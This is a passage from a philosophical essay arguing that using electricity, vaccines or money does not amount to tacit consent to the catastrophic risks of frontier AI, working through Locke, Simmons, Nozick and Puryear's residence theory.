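How much they should know depends on what others have told them. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. As Häggström recounts, they thought this very unlikely, but their report still called for further work. The project was secret, so the public could not have accepted that risk even tacitly. But warnings about AI are now public and frequent. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reports one from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has studied AI for over forty years. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

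A nurse who follows the news has probably heard something like this, so it is fair to say she should know about the danger. But the third premise also requires that she should know what she commits herself to by living as she does. In the daydreamer example, the chairman had at least put a question to the board. Russell warned people about a risk, but neither he nor anyone else told them that they would accept it by using electricity.

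She must also stay by choice. Chung and Schiff (2025) make the most direct criticism on this point in *AI and the Social Contract*, which compares governments' current use of AI with the theories of five philosophers, including Locke. They credit him with the most systematic account of tacit consent, but argue that it is weak because it requires leaving to be a realistic option. Someone who can't file taxes, prove her identity or receive welfare without dealing with an automated system has no practical way out. Living in a place or using a digital service is therefore "insufficient as a moral basis for binding authority".

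Chung and Schiff write about decisions that governments make with AI, such as who receives a benefit, not about catastrophe. Their conclusion concerns authority, Locke's original subject, so it doesn't automatically apply to a waiver. But their reason for it applies more strongly to the nurse. A person who dislikes automated welfare could in principle move to a country without it, however hard that would be. If an AI catastrophe threatened everyone, neither giving up electricity nor emigrating would protect the nurse.

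The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had terms for this difference. As *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) explains, he called a possible harm a *risk* when it depends on a person's own decision and a *danger* when it does not. Once umbrellas are easy to get, for example, someone who goes out without one runs the risk of getting wet. The paper applies this to AI: a practitioner who decides to use it takes a risk, while the people affected by the resulting decisions face a danger that they can hardly avoid. The nurse has no comparable choice, so catastrophic AI is a danger for her, but the third premise requires it to be a risk. The section "What residents must know, intend and choose" discusses whether any standard of knowledge and choice would change that.

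### Who receives the consent, and for how much

The nurse pays a power company and a phone company, but has no dealings with the developers of frontier AI. Under the fourth premise, her consent must still reach someone who is entitled to act on it. A defender could say that it goes to her government, which then allows the developers to proceed. This is more plausible, and closer to Locke, than saying that it goes straight to the developers. On that second view, it is hard to explain how paying her electricity bill could authorise a company she may never have heard of. The section "Whom tacit consent binds and whom it authorises" examines both routes.

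Russell's account of the industry makes the direct route look even less promising. According to Bove, he believes that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to "disarm", but that none of them can do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief. People who are given permission to do something can normally choose not to do it. A surgeon with a patient's consent, for example, may still look at the scans and decide not to operate. If Russell is right, the nurse would be giving her permission to people who feel they have no such choice.

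The fifth premise concerns the size of the danger. People do sometimes accept a risk of death, as patients do before major surgery, so the severity of a danger alone doesn't rule out consent. But a patient can ask about the odds, while nobody can reliably give them for frontier AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would let AI development continue if the chance of human extinction were below 2%, a threshold he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström declines to name his own threshold, but he judges the risk to be well into double-digit percentages, and therefore far above that threshold. The section "Locke's limits on power over life" covers whether Locke's theory allows a person to give anyone else such power over her life.

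He also points out that a threshold like Aaronson's could mislead anyone who applied it to one model at a time. If each new release carried a separate 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98^35). A person who had agreed to one such risk would not obviously have agreed to the whole series, and express consent would let her say which she meant.

The nurse's conduct provides no such information. She uses the same electricity whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in five, and she would keep using it after the thirty-fifth release as she did before the first. If using it shows that she accepts the risk, it shows this equally at every level of risk, including levels almost nobody would accept if asked.

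## What taking a benefit or using money shows

People can benefit from things they never chose to take. In *The Principle of Fair Play*, Simmons (1979) imagines that a mad doctor kidnaps him and injects him with an experimental drug that makes him much stronger and more intelligent. He would have benefited, but he thinks it would be an abuse of language to say he had accepted the benefit.

The second premise compares drawing on a technological civilization with enjoying a government's territory. But if the nurse got her electricity and vaccines the way Simmons got his injection, having them would not show that she had agreed to anything. A defender of the premise therefore has to explain how she takes these benefits, and why taking them would show any agreement to the risks of AI.

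### The neighbourhood loudspeaker

Most benefits of living among other people are less forced than a compulsory injection but less freely chosen than a purchase. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) describes a neighbourhood where some residents find a public address system and decide to entertain everyone with it. They post a list that gives each adult one day a year to play records, read out news and tell funny stories. One resident has occasionally opened his window to listen and enjoyed it. After 138 days his turn comes. Nozick thinks the resident has no duty to take it, because he may have known all along that a year of broadcasts wasn't worth a day of his time.

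Nozick was attacking the principle, defended by the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls, that people who benefit from a joint effort must do their share of the work. The principle bases this duty on fairness to those who produce the benefit rather than on consent, so it could bind someone who never agreed to anything. But the example is also relevant to consent, because listening at a window is poor evidence that the resident has agreed to give up a day, and would be even poorer evidence that he had agreed to something dangerous.

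Simmons replies that the principle covers only people who have accepted a benefit, either by trying to get it and succeeding or by taking it willingly and knowingly. Acceptance is easy to recognise when a benefit is "readily available", meaning that anyone who doesn't want it can easily go without. A man who asks the police to watch his house while he is away has plainly accepted their help. Simmons calls ordinary police patrols an "open" benefit, because they make everyone in the area safer and a person can avoid that only by moving out.

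Simmons allows that people can accept open benefits, but only if they know where the benefits come from and think them worth what they must give up in return. In his example, Willie lives in a neighbourhood where everyone is supposed to spend part of the weekend gardening. Willie likes the tidy streets, but he would rather live in an ugly neighbourhood than give up his free time. Simmons thinks Willie has received the benefit without accepting it, so he is not a free rider, though his neighbours would probably call him one.

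Klosko, in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, points out that people receive public goods whether or not they accept them, so declining one has different implications from declining a good that the provider can withhold. Someone who cancels a newspaper stops getting it, but an army goes on defending a man who says he doesn't want one. The protection he still receives is therefore no evidence that he has changed his mind.

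The nurse benefits from vaccination in both ways. She books her own flu vaccination, so she has accepted it on any reasonable account. She is also safer because thousands of strangers had theirs, and she could avoid that benefit only by keeping away from other people. She likewise chooses to heat her flat with electricity, but it also lights the streets she walks through and keeps the food in the shops cold.

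A defender could set the open benefits aside and rely on the ones she has accepted, but even these may not show consent. Simmons imagines a neighbourhood whose tap water has turned yellow, where a majority votes to dig a public well. One resident, Jones, announces that nothing could make him consent to the scheme, but once the others have dug the well, he takes water from it every night. Simmons thinks that Jones now owes his neighbours a share of the work because he has gone out of his way to get the benefit, but that he still has not consented to the scheme.

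This seems right, and it makes consent harder to infer from the use of a technology. Jones's trips to the well show that he wants water. They would be a sign of consent, and not just conduct that resembles it, only if he and his neighbours shared an understanding that whoever draws water agrees to the scheme's terms. Everyone there would at least know which terms those were, since the well is the only scheme in question.

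### What comes with the electricity

Suppose that taking a benefit normally shows acceptance of whatever comes with it. A customer who orders soup accepts that it will be hot, but not that the waiter will search her coat. The argument then depends on whether the risks of frontier AI come with the nurse's electricity and vaccines as heat comes with soup. There are three gaps between those benefits and the risks.

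A person may have started taking a benefit before the risk existed. Hospitals used electricity and gave vaccines for decades before anyone trained a frontier model, so a nurse near the end of her career began relying on both when there was no risk from such models to accept. A defender of tacit consent can reply that she still relies on them now. A lodger who stays another month after his landlord announces new house rules has probably accepted them, even though they didn't exist when he moved in.

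That reply is fair, so the gap in time isn't decisive by itself. But the landlord owns the room, tells the lodger about the rules and could ask him to leave. The nurse has had no such notice. Even if her power company told her that keeping her supply connected meant accepting the risks of AI, she could reasonably question what the company had to do with those risks.

The benefit can also be separated from the risk. Locke's traveller could hardly have a safe road without laws against robbery, so it would be odd for him to want the road but not the laws. But a person can reasonably want a hospital without wanting a race to build stronger AI. If every developer stopped training new models tonight, hospitals would still be running tomorrow, and any existing system that helps read patients' scans could keep doing so.

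Some benefits are harder to separate from the work that creates the risk. Perhaps one of her patients has a disease that only a much stronger model could find a treatment for, so he could not be treated unless someone built that model. Taking the treatment still would not show that he thought the risk was worth running. Willie could not have had tidy streets without his neighbours' gardening, and he enjoyed the streets while thinking they were not worth the gardening. The patient might also wish that nobody had built the model, and still take the treatment now that it exists.

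Finally, the benefit and the risk may come from different people. The nurse gets her power from an electricity company and her vaccines from drug makers, and neither needs to train frontier models. Nozick argues that people who confer benefits without prior agreement may not then demand payment, and that they have even less claim to payment for benefits somebody else provided. His point about payment also holds for permission. A patient who lets a surgeon operate on her has not given the same permission to someone else at the hospital, however much the hospital has helped her.

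Sometimes the company that provides a benefit also creates the risk. Google, for example, runs an email service and trains frontier models. But using its email does not by itself show consent to that risk, just as buying bread from a baker does not show consent to his making fireworks in the cellar. It also matters whether customers could have the benefit without the risk, and email worked well before frontier AI.

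### The electrician's wages

An electrician who makes her living wiring data centres for a company that trains frontier models may be a harder case than the nurse. Her employer creates the risk, and her wages don't predate it, because the company wants the buildings in order to train stronger systems. Her wages aren't easily separable from the risk either. Some data centres would exist anyway, to store photographs and run payrolls, but she might well lose her job if the race stopped.

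She has also fully accepted her wages, since she applied for the job and signed a contract. If taking a benefit ever shows acceptance of AI risk, it should in her case.

But she has agreed to wire buildings for money. She may also have accepted the ordinary hazards of her trade, such as a shock that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. That doesn't mean she has given up her claim against a company whose model later endangers her life. A woman who works in a whisky distillery owes her income to drinking, but if a drunk driver hits her on the way home, her complaint against him is as strong as a teetotaller's would be.

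A critic could fairly call the electrician inconsistent if she campaigns against frontier AI at the weekend and helps to build it on Monday. He might also say that she shares the blame for what the company does. This more serious charge doesn't help the defender of tacit consent. If she is to blame for helping the company endanger other people, then the company must be wronging those people, which is what the defender set out to deny.

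Some people come closer to consenting. An engineer at the company might read its safety tests, believe there is a real chance of disaster, and take much of her pay in shares because she thinks the gamble is worth it. We could reasonably say that she has accepted the risk to herself. But she has not accepted it for her children or for the nurse, and there are far too few people like her to support a conclusion about everyone in a technological society.

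### One long process of innovation

A defender could reply that these gaps appear only because we are looking at inventions one at a time. Vaccines, electric power and AI all came from the same willingness to try new things. On this view, the nurse who accepts vaccines is benefiting from that whole practice, so she can't disown it when it produces AI.

This argument is better than it may look. The practice existed before any of its products, so the risk no longer comes after the benefit. The risk and the benefit are also hard to separate, because nobody can know in advance which experiments will turn out well. And it matters less that different people made the vaccines and the models if they were all taking part in the same practice.

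But almost anything can count as part of the same practice if we describe the practice broadly enough. Nozick raises this problem when he asks which risky activities a society may forbid. Under one description, he notes, playing Russian roulette on someone else is only a more dangerous way of "having fun", and a hazardous manufacturing process is a more dangerous way of "earning a living". Similarly, training a frontier model, developing a vaccine and adding lead to petrol are all innovation. Someone who is glad of the vaccine has not shown that she accepts everything else that fits that description.

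The practice has always included controls as well as experiments. Researchers normally test a vaccine on volunteers before they give it to the public, regulators refuse to license some drugs, and governments eventually took lead out of petrol. If the nurse's gratitude for medicine commits her to the practice that produced it, it commits her to both. She could accept the whole practice and still want someone to stop a particular AI project.

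Another version of the reply appeals to what the nurse owes earlier generations, who ran risks from which she benefits. Nozick accepts that we are partly "social products", who depend on institutions, customs and languages made by people long forgotten. He denies that this leaves us with "a general floating debt" that the present society can collect and use as it likes. His denial seems especially plausible when the people collecting the debt are not the ones who ran the risks. Even if the nurse did owe something to the first people to try a vaccine, she could hardly repay them by letting an AI company endanger her.

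The reply does establish that a person who has benefited all her life from other people's experiments can't reasonably complain merely because someone has tried something new without asking her. But the complaint against frontier AI is usually that it could kill a great many people, and a person can object to that without disliking novelty.

### How gold made estates larger

In his chapter on property, Locke also applied tacit consent to an arrangement that didn't depend on government. He argued that by using money, people had tacitly agreed that some of them could own much more land than others. This is a closer precedent for extending tacit consent to technology than his example of traveling on the highway.

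Locke starts from the claim that God gave the world to everyone in common. A person makes part of it his own by working on it, as when he gathers acorns or ploughs a field. But he may not take more than he can use. If fruit rots in his store, he has "invaded his neighbour's share" (§37). This limit keeps possessions small as long as people can only eat a surplus or barter it for other things that decay.

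Locke asks us to imagine an island with a hundred families, enough land to grow corn for a hundred thousand times as many, and nothing that could serve as money (§48). Nobody there would have reason to cultivate more than his family could use or exchange. In another example, a man has plums that would rot within a week. He can trade them for nuts that will last a year, and then the nuts for a piece of metal whose colour he likes (§46). Nothing has spoiled in his hands, so he has wronged nobody, and he may keep as much metal as he can get.

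Once a farmer's neighbours also take metal in exchange for food, he has a reason to farm more land. He can sell what his family doesn't eat and keep the metal for as long as he likes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist C. B. Macpherson concluded that Locke's limit on spoilage then stops being meaningful.

Locke argues that gold and silver get their value "only from the consent of men", because they are of little use for food, clothing or transport. He infers that by giving them that value, people "have agreed to a disproportionate and unequal possession of the earth" (§50). They did this "out of the bounds of society, and without compact", simply by tacitly agreeing to use money. Locke thought that without this agreement, the old rule that each person may have as much as he can use would still work, because the world had enough land for twice its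 population (§36).

### Why money is a better model than the highway

Money is a much better analogy than a road for a worldwide technology, because a traveller's obligation ends when he leaves the country, while people accept gold across borders. The analogy also avoids the question of who was entitled to set the terms, which was a problem for the comparison with Locke's landowners. No one has to own money as a whole or announce conditions for using it, because the practice arises from what a great many people do.

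Most importantly, people who use money lose a complaint against others, whereas Locke's traveller only takes on a duty to obey. Before money, a man who fenced off more land than he could use was robbing his neighbours. Once money is in use, he has "a right" to the larger estate (§36), and they can no longer object. The argument about AI requires people to lose a complaint in this way.

Casson, in *John Locke, Clipped Coins, and the Unstable Currency of Public Reason*, argues that this sort of consent is important in Locke's thought because people must already have consented to a language and a currency before they can give the consent that establishes a political society. A defender could argue that we may have agreed to shared technical systems in the same way, since we now depend on them to trade, communicate and even vote.

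The comparison with language also shows that using a shared system may commit people to the rules that make it work without committing them to everything others do with it. A woman who speaks English goes along with its conventions about what words mean, but she still has a complaint against a newspaper that libels her in English.

*By "fancy or agreement"*, an article on Locke's theory of money, similarly contends that consent to money can justify only the inequalities that come directly from commercial exchange, not those from the original appropriation of land. People who willingly buy a merchant's cloth have taken part in making him rich, but they have done nothing comparable to give a landowner his first field. A customer who buys a phone may likewise have accepted the direct consequences of the sale, but a catastrophe from some later AI system is much further removed from that purchase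 than the merchant's profits are from his cloth sales.

The article also argues that money is irreducibly political, so a monetary economy could never have developed in the state of nature. If that is correct, Locke's example loses much of its appeal as a precedent, because it had seemed to show people all over the world changing one another's rights without any government. If money depends on political institutions, we would have to ask what authority those institutions had, the question the defender hoped to avoid.

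### Did anyone agree to the inequality?

Even if people agreed to use money, Locke has to explain why they also agreed to unequal estates. People who consent to one thing don't consent to all of its results. They may consent to results that they could have foreseen and avoided, so we need to ask whether the users of money could have foreseen and avoided unequal estates.

The first person to trade nuts for a piece of metal presumably had no idea that his descendants might own no land. But Locke thinks the effects appeared quickly, since a man who finds something with the use and value of money "will begin presently to enlarge his possessions" (§49). Later users could therefore see that some people were rich and others poor, and could infer that money contributed to the difference. Inequality grows slowly enough for each generation to learn what it is accepting. People who use technology can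 read warnings about AI, but if the warnings are right, the first clear demonstration of the danger might come too late for anyone to learn from it.

The first people to use money could at least refuse it. If a neighbour offered a man gold for his nuts, he could keep the nuts and be no worse off. Someone born into a money economy would struggle to buy bread or rent a room without money, and his refusal to use it would not make anyone else's estate smaller. Nobody gave the users of money a set time to object, as the chairman in Simmons's example gave his board. Locke would not let parents bind their children to a government, and it is hard to see why early traders could have bound their children to the use of money.

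He could answer that each person consents anew whenever he accepts a coin. That would avoid the problem about inheritance, but it would make the difficulty of refusing more important, because the consent would depend entirely on people who can hardly live without money.

In §45, Locke recognises that the inhabitants of some lands had not "joined with the rest of mankind" in using money. He says they had more land than they used, and that the surplus therefore "still lie[s] in common", which meant that newcomers could make it theirs by working on it. Staying out of the agreement to use money did not protect these people from its effects, and may have left them more exposed. A farmer who has never touched a computer would be in a similar position if an AI system caused a catastrophe. If non-users suffer the consequences as much as users do, consent can't be what makes those consequences acceptable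 to everyone who bears them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons is one of many critics who think that consent to the introduction of money cannot justify today's very unequal holdings. He also thinks that Locke underestimated how dependent on the rich the poor would become by working for wages. The objection has some force even for readers who don't mind inequality, because it raises the question of how much an old and vague agreement can cover. Trading nuts for metal falls far short of agreeing to modern fortunes, and using a telephone seems to fall at least as far short of accepting a chance of human extinction.

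### Unequal land and a risk of death

Locke may not need consent to defend unequal property. In Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), Mack derives the inequality from people's rights over their own talents, energy and labour. Some people are more industrious than others, so they acquire more, and money widens the gap by making more complex work and trade possible. If this is right, a rich man is entitled to his estate because of how he acquired it, whether or not his neighbours agreed to use gold.

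Mack's defence would not apply to AI. An engineer's rights over her talents may entitle her to what she makes with them, but they don't entitle her to put other people in mortal danger. If consent contributed little to the justification of property, then property is weak evidence that consent could do much to justify the dangers of AI.

Harm also makes consent harder to infer. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan suggests that if someone takes land and leaves others no worse off, the others have no grounds to object and we can suppose that they consent. If he harms them, their consent is implausible. Locke thought that even people with little property benefited from cultivated land, and he claimed that an English day-labourer was better fed, housed and dressed than a king in America (§41). He could therefore argue that the poor had reason to accept unequal property.

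A defender might say the same about AI, arguing that if it cures enough diseases, almost everyone could be better off on average despite a small chance of catastrophe. That may be so, but it would be a reason to think the gamble is good for the nurse, and it would be just as good a reason if she had never used electricity. The claim would also have to be true, and nobody can check the result of this gamble before it is over, whereas a labourer can compare his wages with the land he doesn't have.

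People who accept inequality by using money can also undo much of it later. Locke says that under a government "the laws regulate the right of property" (§50), and he allows taxes that have the consent of the majority. A society that comes to regret its inequality can therefore tax large estates, but no law could reverse a catastrophe that killed most of its people.

Layman (2015), in *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property*, argues that unequal holdings can be morally objectionable for Locke even when everyone acquired them rightfully. On his reading, natural law aims at people's preservation, which includes their independence from arbitrary power as well as their material needs. When monetary economies leave no land unclaimed, most people become materially better off but more dependent on the will of others. Layman thinks people then have a duty to consent to a civil authority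 that can secure both their material needs and their independence. If he is right, tacit consent to money created a problem that people needed a government to solve, so it could not by itself justify the inequality that followed. A few companies with the power to endanger everyone would present a similar but more severe problem.

Locke thought that by using money people had accepted very unequal shares of the earth, but he did not think they had given up every claim against the rich. In the *First Treatise*, he says that someone with no other means of subsistence has a right to charity from those with more than they need. On Locke's theory, a man who uses coins all his life agrees that his neighbour may own a thousand acres, but if he were starving he could still claim some of the neighbour's food.

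## What residents must know, intend and choose

The argument's third premise holds that residents of a technological society know, or should know, what their way of life commits them to, and that they stay by choice. Most political philosophers reject the matching claim about states because they think few people who stay in a country mean to consent to its government, realise they are consenting, or have much choice about staying. Puryear (2019) argues in *Consent by Residence* that none of these objections succeeds.

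He defends the residence theory, which holds that adults tacitly consent to a state's lawful actions by remaining within its borders. Like Simmons, he separates consenting from promising, and he thinks people do both by staying in a country. The argument about AI needs a waiver from the nurse, and that waiver would be consent in his sense, so his defence helps the argument more than a defence of the duty to obey would. But he writes only about governments and their lawful actions.

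### The sign at the port

Puryear was in much the same position as Raz's park visitor when he visited Barbados. According to a sign outside a port terminal, entering the building counted as "valid consent to screening or inspection". He read the sign and went in, wanting only to reach the streets of Bridgetown. If officers had tried to search him, he could hardly have refused on the ground that he had never intended to consent. He thinks it was enough that he freely did something he knew would count as consent.

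His other example is an insincere consenter. The police find a man at the scene of a crime and ask whether they may search his home. He says yes to avoid suspicion, and this counts as consent even though he plans to turn them away at the door. Simmons came to accept such cases and changed his requirement, so that a person need only intend to *communicate* consent, as the liar does. Puryear answers that he wasn't trying to communicate anything when he walked into the terminal. He knew that going in would signal his willingness, but he wasn't aiming to send the signal or to be searched.

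Simmons could reply that this is a narrow sense of "intend". A man who drills into a wall at six in the morning, knowing that he will wake his neighbours, can't excuse himself by saying that he only meant to put up a shelf. In a looser sense he woke them intentionally, and in that sense Puryear consented intentionally too. The disagreement then looks partly verbal, since Simmons and Puryear would both say that the visitor who understood the sign has consented and that a visitor who couldn't have known about the rule has not.

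Residence raises a further difficulty because many people have never decided to stay where they are. Puryear adapts an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer. A host tells his guests that they may stay as late as they like, but anyone still there after ten agrees to let him charge their credit card towards the cleaning. One guest hears this and means to leave in time, but gets absorbed in a conversation and is still there at half past ten. Puryear thinks the host may charge him. He concludes that people can consent by not doing something even if they don't intend the omission.

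If that is right, the nurse doesn't escape the argument by pointing out that she plugs in a monitor to watch a patient's heart, with no thought of AI companies, or that she never decided to go on living with modern technology. But the less a person has to intend in order to consent, the more her consent depends on what others have told her. The host had made an announcement, and the port had put up a sign. Puryear himself says that without the sign, or any other way to learn the rule, he would have had a valid complaint about a search.

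### Staying willingly in a locked room

The best-known objection to the residence theory is that some residents have no real choice about staying. Hume doubted that a poor peasant or artisan is free to leave his country when he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. He thought such a man no freer than someone who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left it.

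Puryear answers Hume with an example from Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person "he longs to see and speak with". He wakes, is delighted with the company and stays willingly, although he couldn't leave if he tried. Puryear infers that people act voluntarily when they do what they want, whether or not they could have done anything else. Simmons similarly grants that a woman may freely choose to spend the evening at home even if somebody has secretly blocked the doors. His complaint is about people who stay *only* because they have no alternative.

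Puryear guesses that such people probably make up less than a tenth of the United States population. He contrasts the rest with the philosopher Michael Otsuka's example of a woman who climbs a tree to escape a flood. She chooses the tree only because the water is worse, so she acts under duress. Most Americans, Puryear thinks, find living in their country "positively attractive in absolute terms", whether from loyalty, attachment to people and places, or "even just inertia". He offers no survey, and inertia seems out of place on the list, since someone who has never got round to leaving may not find staying attractive at all.

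Still, this part of his account helps the argument about AI most. The nurse would not move to a village without electricity even if somebody gave her a house there. She likes hot showers, and she has watched patients recover from infections that would have killed her grandparents. She is much more like the man with his friend than the woman in the tree. Chung and Schiff objected that people can't realistically opt out of automated systems, but this has less force against someone who doesn't want to opt out.

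Other residents accept technology they don't want because they lack alternatives. A pensioner may own a smartphone only because his bank has closed its branch, and would throw it away if the branch reopened. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, says that exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage also prevent consent from being binding. Puryear accepts this, but thinks that a person is exploited in the relevant way only when others use her lack of options to make her do what she doesn't want to do. Exploitation in this sense would invalidate the pensioner's consent but not the nurse's.

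Puryear makes one more exception, for people whose wants come from brainwashing or something like it. If the man's captor had conditioned him to enjoy the room, his enjoyment would not make his stay voluntary. Puryear doesn't think teaching children to salute the flag goes that far, because it leaves them able to notice reasons for leaving. Some apps may do worse, as a critic of technology might argue, since their designers work hard to make them difficult to put down. The nurse, however, wanted vaccines without being manipulated into wanting them.

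### A note under the door

Locke distinguished between acting voluntarily and being free, but Puryear treats the two as equivalent for his purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* explains that the man in the room stays voluntarily, because he wills to stay, but is not free with respect to leaving, because freedom requires the power both to stay and to leave. Locke used the room to explain a theory of action, and he didn't suggest that the man had consented to anything.

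Consent seems to need more than a willing stay. Suppose the captor pushes a note under the door saying that anyone still in the room at midnight agrees to pay him a hundred pounds. The man reads it, shrugs and goes on talking to his friend. He knows about the note and stays gladly, so he meets both conditions Puryear keeps. Yet it would be very odd to say that he owes the money. He would have been in the room at midnight whatever he thought of the terms, so his being there isn't evidence that he accepted them.

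Huemer has a principle that explains this. Practical Ethics' *What social contract?* reports it as the claim that an act indicates agreement only if the person thinks that not doing it would leave him out of the agreement. The party guest could have stayed out of the agreement by leaving at five to ten. Puryear might answer that the man in the room would happily have paid a hundred pounds for the company. That may be true, but it is a guess about what he would have agreed to if he had been given a choice, and the residence theory is supposed to rest on consent that people have actually given.

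Otsuka tried to answer Hume's objection by proposing better ways to leave. According to Bertram (2003), in *Libertarianism without inequality (5)*, he first proposed that people who wanted to leave a state should have a self-governed plot of land where they could live as well as before. Bertram says he then proposed a range of acceptable states to choose from, because many people couldn't bear to live so far from their families. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Libertarianism without inequality* adds that he thought a more equal division of resources would deal with the cost of leaving for the poor. These proposals improve on Locke's right to sell one's land and leave (§121), but an AI catastrophe could reach the plot of land and all of the acceptable states. If consent by staying depends on having somewhere else to go, nobody could consent to such a risk by staying.

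### Wanting the society and wanting the risk

In a footnote, Puryear says only that people who want to live in a country willingly remain there, not that they also want its government to have authority over them. On his account, willing residence amounts to consent because residents know or should know that it counts as consent. A defender of the argument about AI could likewise say that the nurse needn't want the risk, as long as she wants the life and knows that the risk comes with it.

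Simmons's tenant consented to a rent he resented, but he knew what the rent was. The man in Locke's room wants to see his friend. If he smells gas, his pleasure in the conversation suggests, if anything, that he does not accept the leak, since he would like the evening to continue. Likewise, the nurse's attachment to her life among machines gives her more to lose from a catastrophe than someone who was miserable there would have, so it is poor evidence that she is content to risk that life.

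Hume had a similar doubt about what residence can show. He imagined a usurper who keeps such good order for ten or twelve years that nobody murmurs against him, though the people privately abhor his treason. Then their old prince returns with an army and they cheer him in the streets. They lived as quietly under the usurper as under the prince, so if living quietly is consent, they consented to both equally. Puryear can say that people who abhorred the usurper did not stay willingly, but only by looking at what they felt. Even then, their willingness to live in the country would not show what they thought of its ruler.

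### What a traveller knows about the law

In 1977 the philosopher Harry Beran argued that educated adults already know all they need to consent by residence. In his view, they know that a person who remains in a state on coming of age accepts full membership of it, that the state is an association with rules, and that anyone who freely accepts membership of such an association takes on an obligation to obey its rules. It follows that remaining creates an obligation to obey. Beran allowed that many people never draw this conclusion, but he thought this might well be negligent, because they ought to consider what their new rights and status mean.

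Simmons found the charge of negligence ridiculous. He said that people don't behave as though coming of age divided their political lives in two, and that Beran had merely asserted that they saw it that way. Puryear concedes that ordinary people may not know the first of Beran's claims, but argues that it is enough that they *should* know it. Simmons himself had accepted this principle in the case of a man who orders a meal without realising that he will have to pay. The man must pay unless he could not have been expected to know how restaurants work.

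Puryear uses the example of travel to argue that residents have no excuse. Most educated adults understand that when they visit another country they submit to its government's authority, and that they can't get out of a fine by explaining that they are only visiting. Puryear thinks it would be irrational to believe that people consent to a government by willingly entering its territory but not by willingly remaining in it.

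Like the drivers who take the speed limit to apply to everyone, travellers know that they are subject to local laws, but this isn't the same as believing that they have *consented* to them. A passenger whose plane makes an emergency landing in a country she never meant to visit knows that she may not steal from the airport shop. If ordinary travellers believe only that they are subject to local laws, they can apply that belief to their own countries without concluding that they have agreed to anything.

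Hume made much the same point, writing that implied consent is possible only "where a man imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". Most people think they owe allegiance to their government because they were born under it, and he thought it absurd to infer consent from their conduct when they would deny it if asked. He did allow one good example of tacit consent, that of a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler and laws. That foreigner is in nearly the same position as Puryear at the port.

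Puryear could insist that people ought to know the residence theory is true, but then it would have to be so obvious that an adult with an ordinary education has no excuse for missing it. Simmons studied the subject for decades and rejected the theory. It would be hard to call him inexcusably ignorant, and even harder to say that of the nurse.

### No notice on the electricity meter

The argument about AI requires residents to know something even stranger, that living in a technological society gives AI companies permission to endanger them. Even if everything Puryear claims about states is right, a similar argument can't show that residents know this. He starts from most travellers' belief that visitors come under the local authorities, and extends it to people who stay at home. Nobody holds the corresponding belief about technology. A tourist who flies from a country with frequent power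 cuts to one with a reliable grid doesn't think that by landing she has given AI companies permission to endanger her, so there is no such belief to extend to residents.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes a case in which Daria thinks she is proposing to kiss Ezra, but he thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough. He says yes. His answer is not consent to a kiss, not even defective consent. A nurse who pays her electricity bill is even further from consenting to the catastrophic risks of technological society, because Ezra at least knew that someone was asking him a question.

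A defender may say that this asks for too much detail. Puryear requires people to know what they are consenting to only "at some level of generality", and everyone knows in a general way that technology is dangerous. Di Nucci, in *Consent ain't anything*, gives this reply some support. A householder who lets a plumber repair her boiler consents to whatever the job normally takes, even though she usually has no idea what that is. But Di Nucci adds that we don't consent to just anything, and that a plumber who finds that the repair will be unusually complicated or costly will come back and ask. The nurse may have accepted power cuts, and perhaps even the occasional accident at a power station, in this general way. But a chance of human extinction is like the unusual repair, in that she would need to be asked about it specifically.

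A lodger can accept new house rules by staying on. Di Nucci thinks customers often consent in this way when phone companies and email providers change their terms of use, although most never read them. But he is talking about minor changes that the companies notify their customers about. If an email provider slipped in a clause allowing it to put its customers' lives at risk, nobody would take their silence for agreement.

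A variation on Hume's ship may show the problem more clearly than the original. A woman buys a ferry ticket and walks aboard wide awake. Halfway across, the captain announces that he will test an experimental engine that could blow up the ship, and that everyone who stays aboard accepts the risk. Unlike Hume's sleeper, she did choose the voyage. She has agreed to follow the captain's orders about lifejackets, and she can't complain if the sea is rough. But she hasn't agreed to the experiment, and the captain's announcement doesn't change that, because he made it when she could no longer get off. Winner's remark that people learn the terms of a technology only after signing describes her position fairly well.

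### Whether a warning is a notice

Many experts besides Russell have warned the public about AI. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported this in *'Sock puppets'*, and also quoted the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that superintelligence was closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control.

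Such warnings matter by Puryear's standard, because what people should know depends on what they could easily find out. A resident in late 2026 has much less excuse for never having thought about the dangers of frontier AI than a resident in 1995 had.

But Puryear requires that a person know, or be in a position where she should know, not only what she is consenting to but also *that* she is consenting. Russell, Christiano and Hinton told people about the danger but said nothing about consenting to it. If the sign in Barbados had only warned that officers sometimes search visitors, Puryear would have known what to expect, but he would not have given them any right to search him. Similarly, residents who stay on a street after a newspaper reports a string of burglaries there have not agreed to let burglars in.

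Some warnings weaken a later complaint. A man who reads "Beware of the dog" and climbs over the gate anyway will get little sympathy when the dog bites him, partly because the owner may keep a dog in his own yard and partly because the man could have stayed on the pavement. If the owner let the dog loose in the town and put up posters about it, people who read the posters and still went out to buy bread would not have accepted being bitten.

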